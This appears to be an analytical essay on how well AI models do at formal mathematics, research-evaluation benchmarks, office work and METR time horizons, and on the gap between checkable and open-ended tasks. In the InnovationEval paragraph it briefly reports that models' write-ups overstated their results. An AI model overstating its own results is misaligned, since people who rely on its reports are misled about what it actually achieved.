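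The library is becoming less of an obstacle. The new proof is more than eight times as long as mathlib, and in September Claude finished a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem after working largely by itself for 11 days, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Models can evidently write formal mathematics on a scale people never managed. That helps only in fields where people can define their terms exactly, which still excludes most of medicine and law.

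Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques. But the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, giving his first impression, told Hindustan Times that while OpenAI's proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis combined many familiar ideas, Alpöge and Claude's approach looked completely different.

The usual reply to Marcus is that Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the models now proving theorems also write software, summarise contracts and answer medical questions. Released models provide good evidence for this. The Indian Express reports that Alpöge found a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture with Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that a skilled mathematician then got ChatGPT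 5.5 Pro, which anyone could use, to reproduce the result. The essay therefore doubts that the internal model was more capable than earlier ones, since a fair comparison has to show that older models fail. The reproduction is also a reason to doubt that the disproof needed a special-purpose machine.

But an improvement to a general model may help with only some tasks. Training on millions of checked proofs could make a model far better at mathematics without changing its business advice. A direct test would compare the model's performance on non-mathematical tasks before and after that training. Outsiders can't run this test on unreleased models, but they can test released models on work that has no proof checker, as several groups did this autumn.

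### Two tests of AI research

The results of the two best tests of research ability seem to conflict. In Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 beat human experts at choosing experiments. Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a test in which the best model achieved 15 per cent of what human researchers had achieved in one paper.

TasteVal separates judgement from programming. The model or person under test reads a problem, such as choosing training data for a language model, and describes an experiment in words. The same separate coding agent runs everybody's experiments and reports back. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight problems and used the best human attempt on each as the baseline.

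The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, equivalent to matching the expert's 40 hours of work in about 17. The uncertainty is large because there were so few problems, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison somewhat favours the expert, because it compares the models' average run with the best human run. Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

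Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can invent a method. Researchers had recently published Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a way of training a model on its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave the same problem to models that had never seen the paper and measured how much of the published method's improvement their own methods could match. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Their write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better but still did not fully match the published method, even though they already knew of it.

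| | TasteVal | InnovationEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Choose experiments that raise a score on a set problem | Invent a training method as good as a published one |
| Number of problems | 8 | 1 |
| Human comparison | The best of two or more recruited experts, under the same limits | A paper that had already succeeded |
| Best result | 2.3 times as efficient as the expert | 15 per cent of the human gain |

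The human standard is much higher in the second test. TasteVal's experts had a limited budget and a problem they hadn't chosen, whereas the paper is one success out of all the ideas that researchers in the field had tried, including unpublished ones. Owen and Bye's comparison doesn't rule out that a typical expert given the same task as GPT-5.6 Sol would also get only a small part of the gain. A single method is also a small sample, and Opus 5.5 was not one of the two models behind the headline figures.

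Even so, both results are consistent with models searching quickly among fairly familiar options but rarely producing a new one. TasteVal's trends over time also support this. Since December 2025 the leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Models are therefore reaching a given score much sooner, but the quality of their final results, relative to the expert's, has kept doubling every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

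Neither test covers the choice of problem. A third test, with the confusingly similar name TASTE, comes closer. A model sees pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the test's 92 answers 77 per cent of the time, so a model would need roughly that score to match them. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 per cent at its highest effort. Guessing would average 50 per cent, and with 92 questions chance can move a score by about 10 points either way, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

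Models can speed up research even when people still have to invent the methods and choose the problems. The evaluation group METR investigated how much AI was accelerating work at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities there have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounts for most of the increase. This is strong evidence that the models are useful, but weaker evidence that they could do all of the research themselves.

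### Ordinary work

Epoch AI also tested six models on tasks taken from its staff's own work, such as analysing data centres and writing research reports. People graded the output against the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of the standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

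The kinds of mistakes the models made are more informative than the averages. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. That preference might make models hard to train, because developers often use models to grade answers that no program can check.

Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, falls short of a competent employee on these tasks, which are closer to what most office workers do than proving theorems is. But the tasks come from one organisation, so they are a narrow sample of ordinary work, and the people who set the standard also do the job, so they may notice faults that a customer wouldn't. Work that scores 82 per cent can also be very useful if somebody else completes it.

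### Time horizons

METR instead measures how long a task a model can handle. It gives agents tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have already been timed doing, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model's horizon was about 50 minutes, and the longest horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Leading models have since reached far longer horizons.

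A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily work unsupervised for two hours, because the horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents on its own research tasks rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve through those points, with about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range, gives a horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October. For an 80 per cent success rate, the October curve gives only about a quarter of an hour. These estimates are rough because each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80 per cent figure lies well outside the measured range.

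Success rates also varied widely around the average. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 35 per cent at launching them. They succeeded 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users, although programming is supposed to be what models do best.

### Whether scores rise together

If a single general ability lay behind all these results, a model that did well on one test should also do well on unrelated ones. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is an attempt to put that idea into numbers. It gives each model a capability, *C*, and each test a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *a*, and predicts the model's score like this:

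score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50 per cent. With a steepness of 1, a model two units above the difficulty should get 88 per cent. One number per model can predict many scores only if scores mostly rise and fall together, and across the models of recent years they do. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for the main patterns in a table of models' test scores. The largest pattern was that models that did well on one test tended to do well on almost all the others. The next distinguished models that were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics. He named it "Claudiness" after the Claude models, which showed it most.

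Models' scores for different abilities tend to rise together, but this is weaker evidence of a general ability than it seems. Shoe size and vocabulary also rise together among schoolchildren, because both increase with age. Newer models have similarly had more computing power, data and training of every kind than older ones, so their scores would rise together even if each ability developed separately. A better test is to compare models of the same generation, as one would compare children of the same age.

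In Hong's study, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the Capabilities Index with roughly equal scores, yet they were 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own work. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that benchmark scores predict office work rather loosely once the general upward trend is accounted for.

Correlations between test scores also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If all models score zero at remembering last month's work, that zero has no effect on how closely their other scores agree. The pattern of scores can also change when developers change what they train. Claude models were relatively weak at mathematics in Burnham's data, and a year later Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. A broad improvement may therefore come from one ability that helps with many tasks or from a company working on many abilities at once, and test scores alone can't distinguish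 between the two.

### The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Marcus praised the model but predicted that it would do best in verifiable domains and have many problems with open-ended work. The autumn's results mostly fit this pattern, with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same month as Hong's study.

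The same division appears in mathematics, where Lean can certify a proof but not an explanation. According to The New Indian Express (*An AI-yo moment for mathematics*), Tao said that mathematicians had so far learned "almost nothing" from the Riemann proof, and compared the method to strip-mining. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, made a similar point about OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They argue that a certified answer becomes a solution only when people can understand it and build on it. They add that mathematicians also form concepts and decide which questions are worth asking. AI has advanced most in proving theorems, which is the part of mathematicians' work that is easiest to check.

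A task can be checkable without a formal checker. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) groups mathematics with coding and weather forecasting because all three have plentiful data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers. Today's forecast, for example, can be checked against tomorrow's weather. Cancer research can also have clear answers, but they may take years to arrive. In InnovationEval, a program can measure how well a training method works, but the models still failed. A clear score evidently isn't enough when the task is to come up with an idea far from the known ones.

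There are two possible explanations for the gap. Developers may have trained models mainly on tasks where results are easy to check, in which case models should improve at open-ended work once somebody finds a reliable way to grade it. Or open-ended work may need something the current method doesn't produce, such as a sense of what matters, in which case better grading would help only a little. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a world the second explanation could lead to, in which models solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

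To find out whether the gap is closing, researchers would have to measure both sides on one scale. Test scores are a poor choice because they stop at 100 per cent. Once models get full marks in mathematics, any improvement elsewhere makes the gap look smaller, even if their mathematics is still improving faster. METR's unit, the human working time of tasks that a model completes acceptably half the time, would work better. Researchers could measure it separately for tasks that a program marks and tasks that experts grade without knowing who did them. If it doubled faster for the expert-graded tasks for a couple of years, the gap would be closing.

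The experts would have to agree with one another well enough for their grades to be meaningful, which TASTE shows is hard to arrange. The tasks would also have to be new each time and of kinds that developers had not trained on. Otherwise a company could close the gap one profession at a time by paying for marking schemes, and the result would look much like general improvement. Particular results would also help, such as a model matching a newly published training method without having seen it, meeting Epoch AI's standard for an employee on fresh tasks, or writing an account of the Riemann proof that teaches number theorists something they can use elsewhere.
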